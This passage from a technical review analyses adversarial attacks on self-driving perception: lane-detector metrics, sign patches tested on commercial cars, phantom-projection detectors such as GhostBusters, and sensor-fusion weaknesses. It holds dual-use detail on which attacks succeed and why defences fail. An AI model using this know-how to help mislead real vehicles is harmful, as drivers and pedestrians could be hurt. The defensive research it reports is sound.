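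Standard tests of lane detectors do not measure how far a car would drift. They apply the 20-pixel limit to each point, then count a line as correct if more than 85% of its points pass. Sato and Chen object that nothing about driving justifies these two limits. The tests also give distant points the same weight as near ones, which matter more for steering, and count an error in the neighbouring lane as much as one in the car's own lane.

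They proposed a measure called end-to-end lateral deviation, which lets the detector steer a simulated car:

deviation = largest value of | car's sideways position − lane centre | within a set time

For the four detectors attacked with road patches, the table sets the average deviation within one second beside the standard scores.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1 score | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 68% | 31% | 0.48 m |
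| UltraFast | 60% | 21% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 59% | 13% | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 51% | 14% | 0.72 m |

PolyLaneNet had the lowest F1 score but kept the car closest to the centre. Its detected lines were often too far from the real ones to count as correct, but they ran roughly parallel to them. SCNN had the highest accuracy, but the attack bent its lines heavily. None of the average deviations reaches 0.735 metres, the threshold Sato and colleagues use for leaving a highway lane, although LaneATT's comes close after only one second.

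Simulating a whole drive takes too much computing power to repeat throughout training, so Sato and Chen also developed a measure that needs only one camera frame. The simulator steers once according to the detected lines, then lets the car follow the true lane centre and records the largest deviation. Under attack, this measure's correlation with the full simulation was 0.93 to 0.97. These correlations may be inflated, because each calculation started from the position the attacked car had already reached and so probably included drift from earlier frames.

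A measure in metres still leaves out what lies beside the lane. *EPSM* (2025) compares the average sideways error with a threshold based on the widths of the lane and the car. If the error exceeds the threshold, a further rating depends on how fast the car would hit oncoming traffic. The same half-metre error can then receive a worse score beside an oncoming lane than beside an empty shoulder. But *EPSM* gives near and distant errors equal weight, which conflicts with Sato and Chen's argument that near ones matter more.

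### How errors spread or fade through the software

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on attacks and defences to find out which sensor attacks could affect a vehicle's movement. They drew each attack as a chain that runs from the physical cause, through errors in the software, to a result such as braking or a collision. They rated the errors by how precisely the attacker controls them, how many frames they last and whether they stand out from normal noise. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames cannot get the top rating for duration.

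Object tracking can stop an error or prolong it. A tracker links detections from frame to frame, so it may discard a false pedestrian that appears once and keep a real one that disappears briefly. But once it starts tracking a false object, it also keeps that object through frames where the attack fails.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated a less obvious failure on recorded driving data. They changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and then deleted the car, along with the record of its movement. The new object's record was too short for the software to predict its path, so the system briefly had no forecast for a nearby vehicle. The researchers inserted the wrong label directly, so the test does not show that a light or a patch could cause the mislabelling.

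Prediction can make a small error larger. If a parked car seems to move 20 centimetres sideways in half a second, a simple forecast puts it another 1.2 metres to the side three seconds later. In one demonstration, shifting the vehicle's estimate of its own position by less than a metre made its software wrongly predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

Complete driving software also has steps that remove such errors. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, smooths the recorded paths of objects before predicting where they will go, and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. Earlier studies attacked a type of neural predictor that Apollo uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. An attack that works on a few research models connected in sequence may therefore fail on Apollo.

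Other errors cause harm only in certain situations. A missed stop sign, for example, leads to a collision only if another vehicle or a pedestrian is crossing. A lane error affects the steering more directly because the car follows the detected lane all the time, and no other road user has to be present. In Zhang and colleagues' chain for lane attacks, a false lane that persists from frame to frame causes a planning error, and the car then leaves the road.

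These chains rest on expert judgement, not measured probabilities. Fifteen specialists checked chains for papers they knew well. At least 90% rated the chains correct or largely correct, but only 53% were satisfied with how the method represents uncertainty. The underlying evidence is also thin in places, as the original researchers had tested only four of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that combines sensors.

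### Sign attacks on four commercial cars

Steps like these may explain why attacks that work on research models often fail on products. In a study of commercial sign readers presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, Wang and colleagues tested cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They name five models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but do not say which four they tested or which results belong to which car.

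Researchers printed patches from three published attacks, including Eykholt and colleagues', and put them on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They drove each commercial car past the signs at 5 mph (8 km/h) in bright daylight, three times for each combination. The patches fooled the cars 6.67% of the time, compared with an average of 51.6% for unfamiliar research models in the original papers.

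The results on research models did not predict which attack would work best on the cars. The attack with the highest success rate on those models, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars. Eykholt and colleagues' attack had a rate of 18.9%, but one version of it hid a stop sign from one car in all three runs. The only other successful patch, from a different attack, also worked on that car's stop-sign recognition. Neither attack hid a speed limit sign from that car.

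The researchers demonstrated the cars' memory for signs by showing each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removing it, waiting up to a minute and then driving past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. The researchers describe the effect of this memory with two formulas, shown here in simplified form:

chance of hiding a sign = fᵐ

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

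Here *f* is the attack's success rate at each opportunity to detect the sign, and *m* is the number of opportunities before the car passes it. If *f* is 80% and *m* is 5, the attack hides a real sign 33% of the time but makes the car accept a false one more than 99.9% of the time.

The researchers applied the full formulas to one of the three attacks, which can either hide a sign or show a false one. Against a model the attacker knew, the hiding version worked in 87.1% of frames on average, but its estimated success against a system with memory was 45.1%. The false-sign version's estimated success against such a system was 87.6%. Against unfamiliar models, the estimates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for the false sign. The formulas treat the opportunities as independent. If failures tend to occur together, hiding a sign is easier than these figures suggest and showing a false one is harder.

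Sign memory can't fully explain why the patches mostly failed. No patch on the stop sign fooled the one car without this feature, and the only car fooled by any patch had it. The commercial systems may have differed too much from the models used to design the patches.

The low test speed may also have made hiding a sign unusually hard, so the low success rate on the commercial cars may not hold at normal speeds. If a car can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it, it has about 13 opportunities to do so at 5 miles per hour but only two at 35 (56 km/h). By the first formula, an attack that succeeds 80% of the time at each opportunity would hide the sign 5% of the time at the lower speed and 65% at the higher one.

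Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by the five brands, although the researchers tested one model from each of four. The 2019 paper *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving conditions. The two studies are compatible, since both suggest that an attack can work reliably on one product without working on others.

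Neither study measured steering. The error from a false lane or a hidden sign has to persist to cause a wrong manoeuvre, whereas a phantom may need to appear only for a moment to trigger braking. The physical lane tests on full-size cars used a Tesla or openpilot, so there is much less evidence about how well lane attacks transfer between products.

### Closed-loop tests of newer driving models

Some recent studies still judge an attack by single images. *PhysPatch* (2025) tests patches against general models that process images and language, using only the first frame of each of 1,000 driving scenes. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator that tests whether a system can complete long tasks while the scene responds to it.

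Wong and colleagues' closed-loop tests in CARLA provide the clearest evidence that a wrong prediction need not change the car's course. Their steering patches misled the image model of one driving system, TCP, into planning a path to the left, but the car did not turn left because the rule that steers towards the next satellite-positioning target overrode the model. Their patches did stop the car with all three driving systems tested, and in each of three repeated trials with TCP.

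The researchers then replaced the model's output with a constant command to turn left, a stronger error than any patch could guarantee, but the car still stayed in its lane. When they switched off the rule, the patch made TCP leave its lane. The patch did not work on NEAT, the second system with such a rule, even without the rule, probably because NEAT's steering controller did not respond to the altered path. On TCP, the rule alone makes a steering attack impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

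This protection depends on a route and an accurate position. The simulator supplied both, and the attacker could not alter the satellite signal. The tests also used only one town and systems published in 2021 and 2022, so they do not show that newer models are equally well protected.

Driving models that use language have produced less reassuring results. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* compares three of them (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) in two simulated scenes. In one, a car approached a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h, and the patch was on a bus shelter. In the other, it drove at 85 km/h past a patch on a billboard, with a concrete barrier on the car's right.

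The models recommended the attacker's chosen action, such as accelerating towards the crossing or turning right towards the barrier, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without the patches, they gave inappropriate advice in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. The errors lasted 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average. With frames sampled every half second, that is roughly three to four seconds, longer than the 2.5-second limit.

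This many errors in a row could be dangerous if the car followed the recommendations. But the success rate counts recommendations, not collisions or lane departures, and "turn right" does not specify how sharply to turn. A separate controller or safety rule could still limit the turn, as in Wong and colleagues' tests.

*Off the Rails* measures planned paths instead of advice. One of its measures is time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if they kept the same speed and direction. Its patches raised the share of unsafe times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for a planner called DiffusionDrive. Another planner, GTRS-Dense, was much less sensitive to the patches, although it performed badly when the researchers altered the camera images digitally. All of these tests used recorded drives, so the model could not recover from an error or make it worse.

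Unlike the resistant systems that Wong and colleagues describe, a recent version of Openpilot steered into simulated accidents because of two bright strips. Whether a false detection moves the car depends on what the rest of the software checks, which differs between systems.

### Experiments, accidents and deliberate misuse

These experiments can't show whether anyone has attacked cars on public roads. Researchers chose the sites, prepared the markings and often knew the software in advance. Reviews of the research don't show this either. Zhang and colleagues, for example, searched academic databases, not police files or crash records.

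To confirm a malicious attack, investigators would need evidence that someone meant to mislead vehicles and that a car's software responded. A prank may be deliberate but not meant to cause harm, and an odd marking on the road does not prove that any car followed it. A car can also misread a scene without an attacker, as when a Tesla mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign.

Once the projection ends, investigators would have to rely on camera footage, the car's stored data or a witness. Without these, a crash caused by projected light could look like an ordinary steering error.

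## Can the camera alone tell a projection from the real thing?

A false sign or lane line cannot affect how the car drives if the software rejects it before planning a path. Checking the camera image is the cheapest way to do this, since it needs no extra sensor. Nassi and colleagues built such a check, GhostBusters, after their phantoms fooled a Tesla and a Mobileye camera. It classifies each road sign that the ordinary detector finds as real or fake.

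### Four clues and a fifth network

The researchers compared hundreds of phantoms with real objects and listed seven features that can reveal a phantom in an image: its size, viewing angle, focus, context, surface, light and depth. GhostBusters checks the last four, using a small neural network for each.

| Network | What it receives | What can expose a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The area around the sign, with the sign blanked out | A place where no sign belongs, such as the sky |
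| Surface | A close-up of the sign in full colour | Bricks or leaves showing through |
| Light | The brightest colour value at each pixel of the sign | More light than a painted sign would reflect |
| Depth | The movement of the scene between two frames | No gap between the sign and what lies behind it |

The depth network relies on optical flow, which measures how far each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. For a car driving straight ahead,

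shift ≈ distance from image centre × distance driven / distance to the object

Suppose the car moves half a metre between frames, and a real sign 20 metres ahead appears 200 pixels from the centre of the image. The sign shifts by about 5 pixels, while a building 60 metres away, beside it in the image, shifts by less than 2. If the sign is instead projected on a wall 20 metres away, the sign and the wall around it both shift by about 5 pixels. A real sign screwed to that wall would shift the same way, so depth alone cannot distinguish it from a projection.

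The fifth network combines values from an inner layer of each of the other four. These values carry more detail than a plain "real" or "phantom". Nassi and colleagues chose this design because a single network would rely on the most obvious clue, such as brightness, and an attacker who corrected that clue could get past it. In the tests, the four networks gave conflicting answers on 90% of the images.

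### What the committee caught

The researchers filmed real signs while driving through a city at night, then drove past phantom signs projected onto nine surfaces. They trained the system on 20,432 of these images and tested it on 5,108. The context network also learned from 20,658 road images that showed where signs do and do not belong.

*Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks* (2023), the group's magazine article, reports that GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs, while one ordinary network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. A patent application for the detector, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), gives the ordinary network's rate as only 90.6%. The researchers tested two thresholds, so the higher figure may come from a different one. The committee missed either a quarter as many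 phantoms as the single network or about a sixteenth as many, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

The application also lists results for different combinations of the four networks, all with no real sign rejected:

| Networks used | Phantoms caught |
|---|---|
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
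| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |

Surface and depth account for nearly all of the detection. Combining light with surface gave a much worse result than surface alone, probably because the threshold must allow no false alarms. If one real sign gets a very suspicious score, the threshold has to rise above it, and then every phantom may pass. The result can therefore depend on a handful of images.

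Depth was added late. The early 2020 version used only the other three clues and caught 97.6% of phantoms while mislabelling 2% of real objects, according to *Phantom Menace*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. At that rate, a car passing 100 real signs an hour would mislabel two of them.

GhostBusters is small and fast, with about a million parameters and an average time of 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card. That average comes from batches of 500 signs, so a single sign on a car's own computer could take longer. Seven published sign detectors accepted about 90% of the phantoms on average. When the researchers added GhostBusters to check the signs they detected, fewer than 1% of the phantoms were accepted.

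However, a single miss is enough to fool a car that remembers signs. If GhostBusters has a 0.6% chance of missing a phantom each time it checks, and the checks are independent, a phantom checked five times will get through at least once about 3% of the time.

### How much the zero proves

The researchers set the threshold so that no real sign in the test images crossed it. Any detector can reach zero that way, so the useful question is how many real signs it would reject on a new drive. If *p* is the true share, the chance that *n* independent real signs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

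(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The article does not give the split between real signs and phantoms. If half of the 5,108 test images showed real signs, *n* is 2,554 and the bound is about 0.12%. At that rate, which is the pessimistic end of the range, a car that passes 100 signs an hour might reject a real one every 8.5 hours. If the threshold is set just above the most suspicious real sign in the test, the expected rate is 1 / (n + 1), or one sign in about 26 hours.

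Both figures assume that the images are independent, but the images came from videos, in which one sign can appear in many frames. If each real sign appeared in ten test images, the test would cover only about 255 signs, and the bound would rise to 1.2%, or about one rejected sign every 50 minutes.

Training and test images also seem to have overlapped in other ways. The patent application mentions that the test set included phantoms on surfaces absent from the training set, which is a strength, but the wording implies that other surfaces appeared in both. Neither document mentions keeping all the frames from a drive in the same set. If the researchers split the frames at random, two nearly identical pictures of one sign could have been used, one for training and the other for testing.

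The real signs and the phantoms also came from separate recordings, which is a weakness because a network can learn to tell the recordings apart by the streets or the camera settings instead of by the projection. The article recommends collecting data with a projector on the roof of the moving car, because the phantom then stays at a fixed place in the picture. A phantom from a roadside projector would grow and drift across the picture as the car approached, so a depth network trained on the rooftop kind might learn the wrong pattern of movement.

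The real signs were all filmed at night, which suits projections but leaves the daytime false-alarm rate unknown. The described data also contain no digital billboards. A screen is smooth and emits its own light, so the results for projections do not show whether GhostBusters would have detected the stop sign in the McDonald's advertisement.

### Attackers who know about the check

Nassi and colleagues also attacked GhostBusters with eight white-box methods for computing adversarial examples. The committee stayed more accurate than any single member, by more than 50% on average. Nassi and colleagues argue that an attacker controls only the projected pixels and has to meet four requirements at once. Projecting onto a smooth surface hides the texture, for example, but smooth surfaces are seldom found where a sign belongs.

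The argument is plausible for signs, and the physical limits it describes are real. But the comparison with single networks does not show how many adapted phantoms would get past the whole committee, and the article reports no test with the adapted patterns projected in front of a camera.

The tests also covered only attacks that try to get a phantom accepted as real. An attacker might instead shine light on a real stop sign so that it looks projected, and GhostBusters would then discard a sign that the detector had correctly identified.

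### Why a lane line is harder to judge than a sign

GhostBusters checks for flatness in things that should stand on a post, but a lane line is supposed to be flat. Painted and projected lines move with the asphalt in the same way as the car approaches, so optical flow cannot distinguish them. The context network would not help much either, because a projected lane line appears on the road, where lane lines belong.

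Surface texture is less help in identifying a projection on a road than on a brick wall, because the grain of the asphalt shows through thin or worn paint as well as through projected light.

Light is more promising. A painted line reflects a fixed share of whatever falls on it, whereas a projector adds a fixed amount. Take the earlier example of a street lit at 10 lux, where a projected line needs another 40 lux to look five times as bright as the asphalt. If the car's headlights then add 40 lux to the same stretch of road, the ratio becomes

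(50 + 40) / 50 = 1.8

Real paint would stay at least five times as bright as the asphalt. A brighter projector could restore that ratio up close, but the line would then look far too bright from further away. The change in contrast as the car approaches could therefore expose the projection.

The patent application suggests a similar method for signs, shining a light on an object to see how it responds. Nassi and colleagues did not test this on lane lines. The method would not work on a false line in real paint, or on strips of sunlight, because they are far brighter than headlights.

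### Checking that a reported line exists

Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, designed a check for lane lines specifically. It works after the lane detector and needs only the camera image and the reported position of each line:

1. The software fits a smooth curve to the points of the reported line.
2. At each point along the curve, it cuts out a narrow row of pixels across the line.
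3. It stacks the rows into a small upright picture, 128 by 40 pixels, in which a real line looks straight whatever the bend or perspective.
4. A network with three layers decides whether the picture shows a real lane line.

The researchers took their real examples from the labelled lines in TuSimple, the collection of highway images. They made false ones by drawing curves that start on a real line and leave it further ahead. A typical false example is therefore a strip of road with no continuous paint along it.

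This makes the check well suited to attacks like the dirty road patch, where the false lane exists only in the detector's output. A projected line, however, would appear in the small picture as a long bright stripe, just as paint does, so the network would have no basis for rejecting it. The same is true of a line of sunlight. Tracking over time worked better against sunlight than filtering the image did.

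Xu and colleagues tested the check only on altered digital images, with LaneNet as the lane detector. One attack changed every pixel slightly. Others inserted a square patch, in one case scaled to look about three feet (0.9 metres) wide and lying on the road. They then adapted the attacks to fool the check as well. The table shows how the misses depend on how many real lines the software may reject.

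| Real lines rejected | False lines missed, every pixel changed | False lines missed, road patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.6% | 9.9% |
| 2% | 21.0% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 8.2% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 1.0% |

The paper's main results use a setting that wrongly rejects about 5% of real objects. That rate is a much bigger problem for lane lines than for signs, because the car checks its lane in every frame. With two lines and 20 frames a second, the software would reject a real line twice a second on average. These errors would probably cluster on worn or shaded lines, which are already the hardest to detect. At 1%, wrong rejections are rarer, but half of the adapted whole-image attacks succeed.

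The adapted attacks were also weaker than they could have been. The researchers fooled the lane detector first and the check second, and changes made for the second step could undo the first. Repeating the two steps made the attack less successful, which suggests that they interfered with each other. Xu and colleagues leave a joint attack on both networks to future work.

The patch results need particular caution because the check was run on stretches of plain road that the detector might never have called a lane. The patches changed the detector's output only near the patch, so the researchers cut out the small pictures along the line the attacker wanted instead of the line the detector reported.

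The cost in speed was small. The whole lane-detection program slowed from 29.8 to 27 frames a second.

### Newer detectors and newer tricks

*PhaDe* and *DeGhost*, both from 2024, present two more phantom detectors and cite Nassi and colleagues' 2020 paper. Their titles describe detecting phantoms for autonomous vehicles and recognition systems, the same general task as GhostBusters.

The similarly named GhostBuster, in the singular, defends against a different attack. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) built it in *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* to counter their own flickering lamps. One part detects the coloured stripes on a sign, and another tries to restore the sign's natural appearance before classification. Repair makes sense here because the sign is real, and discarding it would help the attacker.

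The repair was partial. Classification accuracy returned to 100% in just over 5% of trials, and to 80% in just over half.

Some newer attacks do not use projected light. *PHANTOM* (2025) studies anamorphic pictures, flat images drawn to look three-dimensional from one viewpoint. The attack takes effect within 6 to 10 metres of the target, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.4 to 0.7 seconds. A print on the road reflects light like any other surface, so a check for excess brightness would miss it. Optical flow should still show that the "object" lies flat on the ground, and two frames might be enough. Waiting for consistent results across several frames, however, would use up much of the time left for braking.

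In *PHANTOM*'s simulation, the attack also affected other cars. The deceived vehicles sent false emergency warnings by radio, and the peak age of the information reaching other cars rose by up to 89%.

### Training on phantoms

Nassi and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the training data. If so, one remedy is to add phantoms to the detector's training images. Another is to train a separate check, such as GhostBusters, on phantoms. This leaves the original detector unchanged, and the check is easier to replace when a new attack appears.

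This differs from the adversarial training that Lovisotto and colleagues tried, in which the network learned to recognise a real stop sign under a disruptive pattern. With a phantom, the network should ignore the sign. Both kinds of picture show light projected onto a surface, so a car maker who trained on only one kind might teach the network that projected light always means a real sign or always means a fake one. The training set needs both phantoms and real signs under odd lighting.

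Projected lane lines pose a more basic problem. Nguyen and colleagues, who used them to steer small research cars off course, point out that these lines exploit what the model is meant to do. A network that follows bright lines on a dark road is behaving correctly when it follows a projected one. Training can teach it to tell projected lines from real ones only if the image contains some difference between them, such as the drop in contrast under headlights. If the two look the same in a single frame, more examples will not help, and the network would either keep accepting both or start rejecting real lines.

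Nine surfaces are also too few to represent the variety of wet, patched and worn roads that cars drive on.

### The price of ignoring something real

Because phantoms are rare, a detector that looks almost perfect in testing can still be wrong nearly every time it rejects a sign. Suppose one detected sign in a million is a phantom. Among a million signs, a detector with GhostBusters' 99.4% detection rate would almost certainly catch the one phantom, but at the expected false-alarm rate of 1 in 2,555, it would also reject about 390 real signs.

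Because rejecting a real object is dangerous, the check described in the patent application is designed to reject fewer real objects, even though it misses more phantoms as a result. When the check rejects something, it sends a warning to the decision software, which can weigh the warning with other information, so the car is not required to ignore the object.

Braking for a phantom pedestrian on an empty road is a nuisance, and in dense traffic it can cause a rear-end crash, but driving on towards a real person can kill. A sensible response to a suspected phantom is therefore to slow down while the camera gathers more frames. GhostBusters' results include no false-alarm rate for pedestrians. The application claims the method for pedestrians and vehicles, but the researchers trained and tested it on signs.

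Wrongly rejecting a lane line is often less serious. If the software rejects only the left-hand line of a lane 3.6 metres wide, it can place the centre 1.8 metres to the left of the right-hand line and keep steering. If it rejects both lines, it has to hand the steering back to the driver, who may not be ready. Xu and colleagues leave open which response to an alarm is safest.

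## Do LiDAR and radar remove the problem?

A camera-based check like GhostBusters has to recognise a projection by its appearance. LiDAR and radar can test it with their own signals, which have no solid object to bounce off when the object is only projected light. But a car still needs a rule for what to do when its sensors disagree.

### What the sensors should measure

The picture of a pedestrian that seems to stand 10 metres ahead and 0.7 metres tall actually covers the road from 10 to 20 metres ahead, so LiDAR should measure a range of distances and place every point at road height. A real person of that size would return points from a single distance, at heights up to 0.7 metres above the road, and would block the laser from reaching the road behind them.

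How clearly LiDAR shows whether a person is there depends on the sensor. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) lists one sensor with 16 beams spread over 30 degrees and another with 128 over 40 degrees. If the beams are evenly spaced, an adult 1.7 metres tall and 40 metres away would appear as one or two rows of points on the first sensor and seven or eight on the second. Missing points from the first sensor are therefore weak evidence that nobody is there.

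A lane line is flat, so LiDAR has to find it by its reflectivity. The glass beads in road paint reflect laser pulses just as they reflect headlights, so the paint stands out from the asphalt. A projector brightens the asphalt for a camera but does not change how the asphalt reflects a laser pulse. The slanting false line in the 3.6-metre lane should therefore be missing from the LiDAR data.

The table lists the expected readings. All of them are inferences from how the sensors work, not test results.

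| False input | Shape in the LiDAR data | Reflectivity in the LiDAR data | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected pedestrian | Flat road | Unchanged | No echo from a body |
| Projected lane line | Flat road | Unchanged | No useful signal |
| Strip of sunlight | Flat road | Unchanged | No useful signal |
| Painted false line | Flat road | A line appears | No useful signal |
| Stop sign on a video screen | A real, upright screen | No trace of the sign | Possibly an echo from the screen |

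LiDAR would make a painted false line more convincing, because it would detect the line too. Stickers one centimetre wide might fall between the laser points and go undetected. The result for the dirty road patch would depend on whether the lane lines redrawn on top reflect a laser as well as road paint does.

The screen is a harder case than the projected pedestrian because it is a solid object, so a check for depth alone would accept it. The software would also have to detect that the object is a large rectangle instead of a sign on a post.

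### How well LiDAR finds lane lines

*Road Markings Segmentation from LIDAR Point Clouds using Reflectivity Information* (Certad, Morales-Alvarez and Olaverri-Monreal, 2022) tests LiDAR lane detection without a camera. The program finds the road surface in a scan and removes kerbs and other low structures. It then chooses a reflectivity threshold for each laser beam to separate paint from road, and fits straight lines to the bright points that remain.

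They recorded data at 60 km/h on a test track and 100 km/h on highways, then ran the program on randomly chosen scans. Precision is the share of points the program accepted as lane markings that really were markings. Recall is the share of real marking points that the program found.

| Conditions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Test track, sun straight ahead | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| Test track, normal light | 97.9% | 94.5% |
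| Highway, daylight | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Highway, cloudy evening | 96.7% | 95.1% |

The researchers found no detectable difference between light levels. *Are Work Zones and Connected Automated Vehicles Ready for a Harmonious Coexistence?* (2021), a review of research on roadworks and automated cars, also says that LiDAR lane detection is less sensitive to shadow, sunlight and darkness than camera-based detection. Both findings support the inference about projected lines and strips of sunlight, but neither source reports a test with deliberately misleading light.

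But a line missing from the LiDAR data does not prove that the camera is wrong. At high speed, Certad and colleagues' program filtered out the points on dashed lines because they were so sparse. The researchers also tried to test the program in rain, but their LiDAR could not detect a road covered with water. On such a road, a car that rejected every line its LiDAR failed to confirm would have no lane lines.

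Combining several scans gives a denser picture, as *Building a Winning Self-Driving Car in Six Months* (2018) describes, but at ten scans a second, five scans take half a second, and a car at 72 km/h travels 10 metres in that time. A fixed reflectivity threshold is also sensitive to changes in the surroundings and the type of sensor, according to *LiDAR-based HD Map Localization using Semantic Generalized ICP with Road Marking Detection* (2024).

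### The painted wall

The best-known public demonstration of what LiDAR adds is a YouTube video from March 2025. Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer, drove a Tesla Model Y towards a wall painted to look like the road continuing behind it. The Tesla crashed through the wall, while a car with LiDAR stopped. LiDAR measures the distance to the wall regardless of what is painted on it.

Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot instead of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving software, and that the other car came from Luminar, a company that made LiDAR. They also said that Autopilot seemed to switch off just before the impact, but that does little to excuse the crash, because the Tesla should already have been braking by then.

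The choice of software and hardware is a more serious objection. In the later painted-wall test reported by InsideEVs, a Tesla Model Y with HW3 hardware also failed to stop, but a Tesla Cybertruck with the newer HW4 stopped. A car without LiDAR can therefore detect such a wall, at least sometimes. Neither demonstration included enough runs to estimate a failure rate.

### Which cars carry LiDAR or radar

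Robotaxis commonly have both LiDAR and radar. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists Waymo, Pony.ai and Baidu's Apollo as Level 4 systems that combine sensors, typically cameras and LiDAR.

Cars sold to the public vary more in which sensors they carry. Many use radar for adaptive cruise control, but Tesla began leaving it out of new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America in 2021. Mercedes-Benz used LiDAR for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, and Chinese makers such as Nio and Li Auto fit it to many of their models. Volvo launched the EX90 with LiDAR but dropped the sensor for the 2026 model year.

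A car may also have a sensor but not use it for every task. For example, it may use LiDAR for emergency braking but rely on the camera for lane centring, in which case the LiDAR would not help against a false lane line.

### Why a car may brake for something only the camera detects

Suppose the camera reports a pedestrian and the radar detects nothing. If *p* is the chance that the person is real, braking is the cheaper choice when

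p × cost of hitting a person > (1 − p) × cost of a false stop

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as costly as a false stop, the car should brake whenever *p* is above about 0.1%.

A missing radar detection rarely makes *p* that low. For example, a camera might report 1,000 pedestrians, of which 990 are real and 10 are false. If the radar misses 10% of the real pedestrians and never confirms a false one, it will fail to confirm 99 real pedestrians and all 10 false ones. A pedestrian reported only by the camera is therefore real in 99 of 109 cases, or 91%.

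Ignoring the camera would be the better choice only if the radar missed fewer than about one real pedestrian in 100,000. If the risk of a rear-end crash makes hitting a person only 20 times as bad as a false stop, the limit rises to about one in 2,000, which is still demanding.

The calculation makes it plausible that the Tesla braked for the projected pedestrian as a precaution, as Nassi and colleagues guessed. But it shows only that such a policy would be sensible, not that Tesla had adopted it. The car would also have braked if its software never checked pedestrian detections against radar data, or if the radar routinely discarded echoes from stationary objects.

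Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by projecting the same figure with and without a radar reflector at its apparent position. If the car braked harder with the reflector, its software must have been combining camera and radar data.

Wrongly ignoring a lane line is usually less dangerous, so there is less reason for a car to rely on a line that only the camera detects. On a dry road with good LiDAR data, the car could give such a line little weight.

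A separate sensor helps most clearly when the camera misses something real. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* showed in simulation the importance of giving emergency braking its own sensor. If the brakes share a camera with the rest of the system, one patch can mislead both. Attacks that steered the car sideways remained hard to stop.

### How fusion handles disagreement

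Sensor fusion can happen at different stages. In late fusion, each sensor's software finds objects separately and the system then matches the results. One common test projects the LiDAR's box onto the camera image and measures how much the two boxes overlap:

overlap score = area shared by both boxes / total area covered by them

Two equal boxes 100 pixels wide score 0.67 if one is shifted sideways by 20 pixels, and 0.33 if it is shifted by 50. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would treat the first pair as one object and the second as two.

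Late fusion can show that the sensors disagree, but the system still needs a rule to resolve the disagreement. The table shows what would happen under three simple rules if an attack misled only the camera.

| Rule | Phantom pedestrian | Real pedestrian hidden from the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Accept what either sensor detects | Car reacts to the phantom | Car detects the person |
| Accept only what both detect | Car ignores the phantom | Car misses the person |
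| Follow the LiDAR | Car ignores the phantom | Car detects the person |

Following the LiDAR looks best in the table only on the assumption that the LiDAR is right. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) suggest that LiDAR-only attacks have worked on Baidu's Apollo because it gives LiDAR results more weight. They write that software can raise an alarm when two sensors disagree, but that which one to trust "remains uncertain".

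Early fusion combines the data before the system has identified any objects. In one design, the software finds the camera pixel matching each LiDAR point and attaches the pixel's visual information to the point. A projected pedestrian has no points of its own, so its image would be attached to points on the flat road. The next network would have to distinguish a flat patch of road that looks like a person from a real person.

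Other early-fusion designs turn camera pixels into 3D points and add them to the real LiDAR points. Cheng and colleagues consider these designs easy to attack through the camera, because an error in the image directly creates points in the wrong place.

Feature-level fusion, which Cheng and colleagues count as a form of early fusion, is the usual choice in recent research models. Separate networks turn the image and the LiDAR scan into features, which are numbers that describe the scene, and a further network combines them. In simplified form,

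fused feature = Σ (weight × camera feature) + Σ (weight × LiDAR feature)

If an attack raises a camera feature by 5 and that feature has a weight of 0.2, the fused feature rises by 1, even though the LiDAR data are correct. The sum doesn't include a check that the sensors agree. The weights come from training, so the network may never have learned how to handle a person who appears in the image but has no depth.

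### Objects shaped to fool both sensors

Research on these weaknesses is still limited. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception and found that most targeted a single sensor.

Cao and colleagues attacked the camera and the LiDAR with one object. Stickers change an object's colours but hardly affect a LiDAR scan, so the researchers changed its shape, which affects both. Their program started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on its surface by about three centimetres on average. After each change, it calculated how the object would appear to both sensors and adjusted the shape to make detection less likely.

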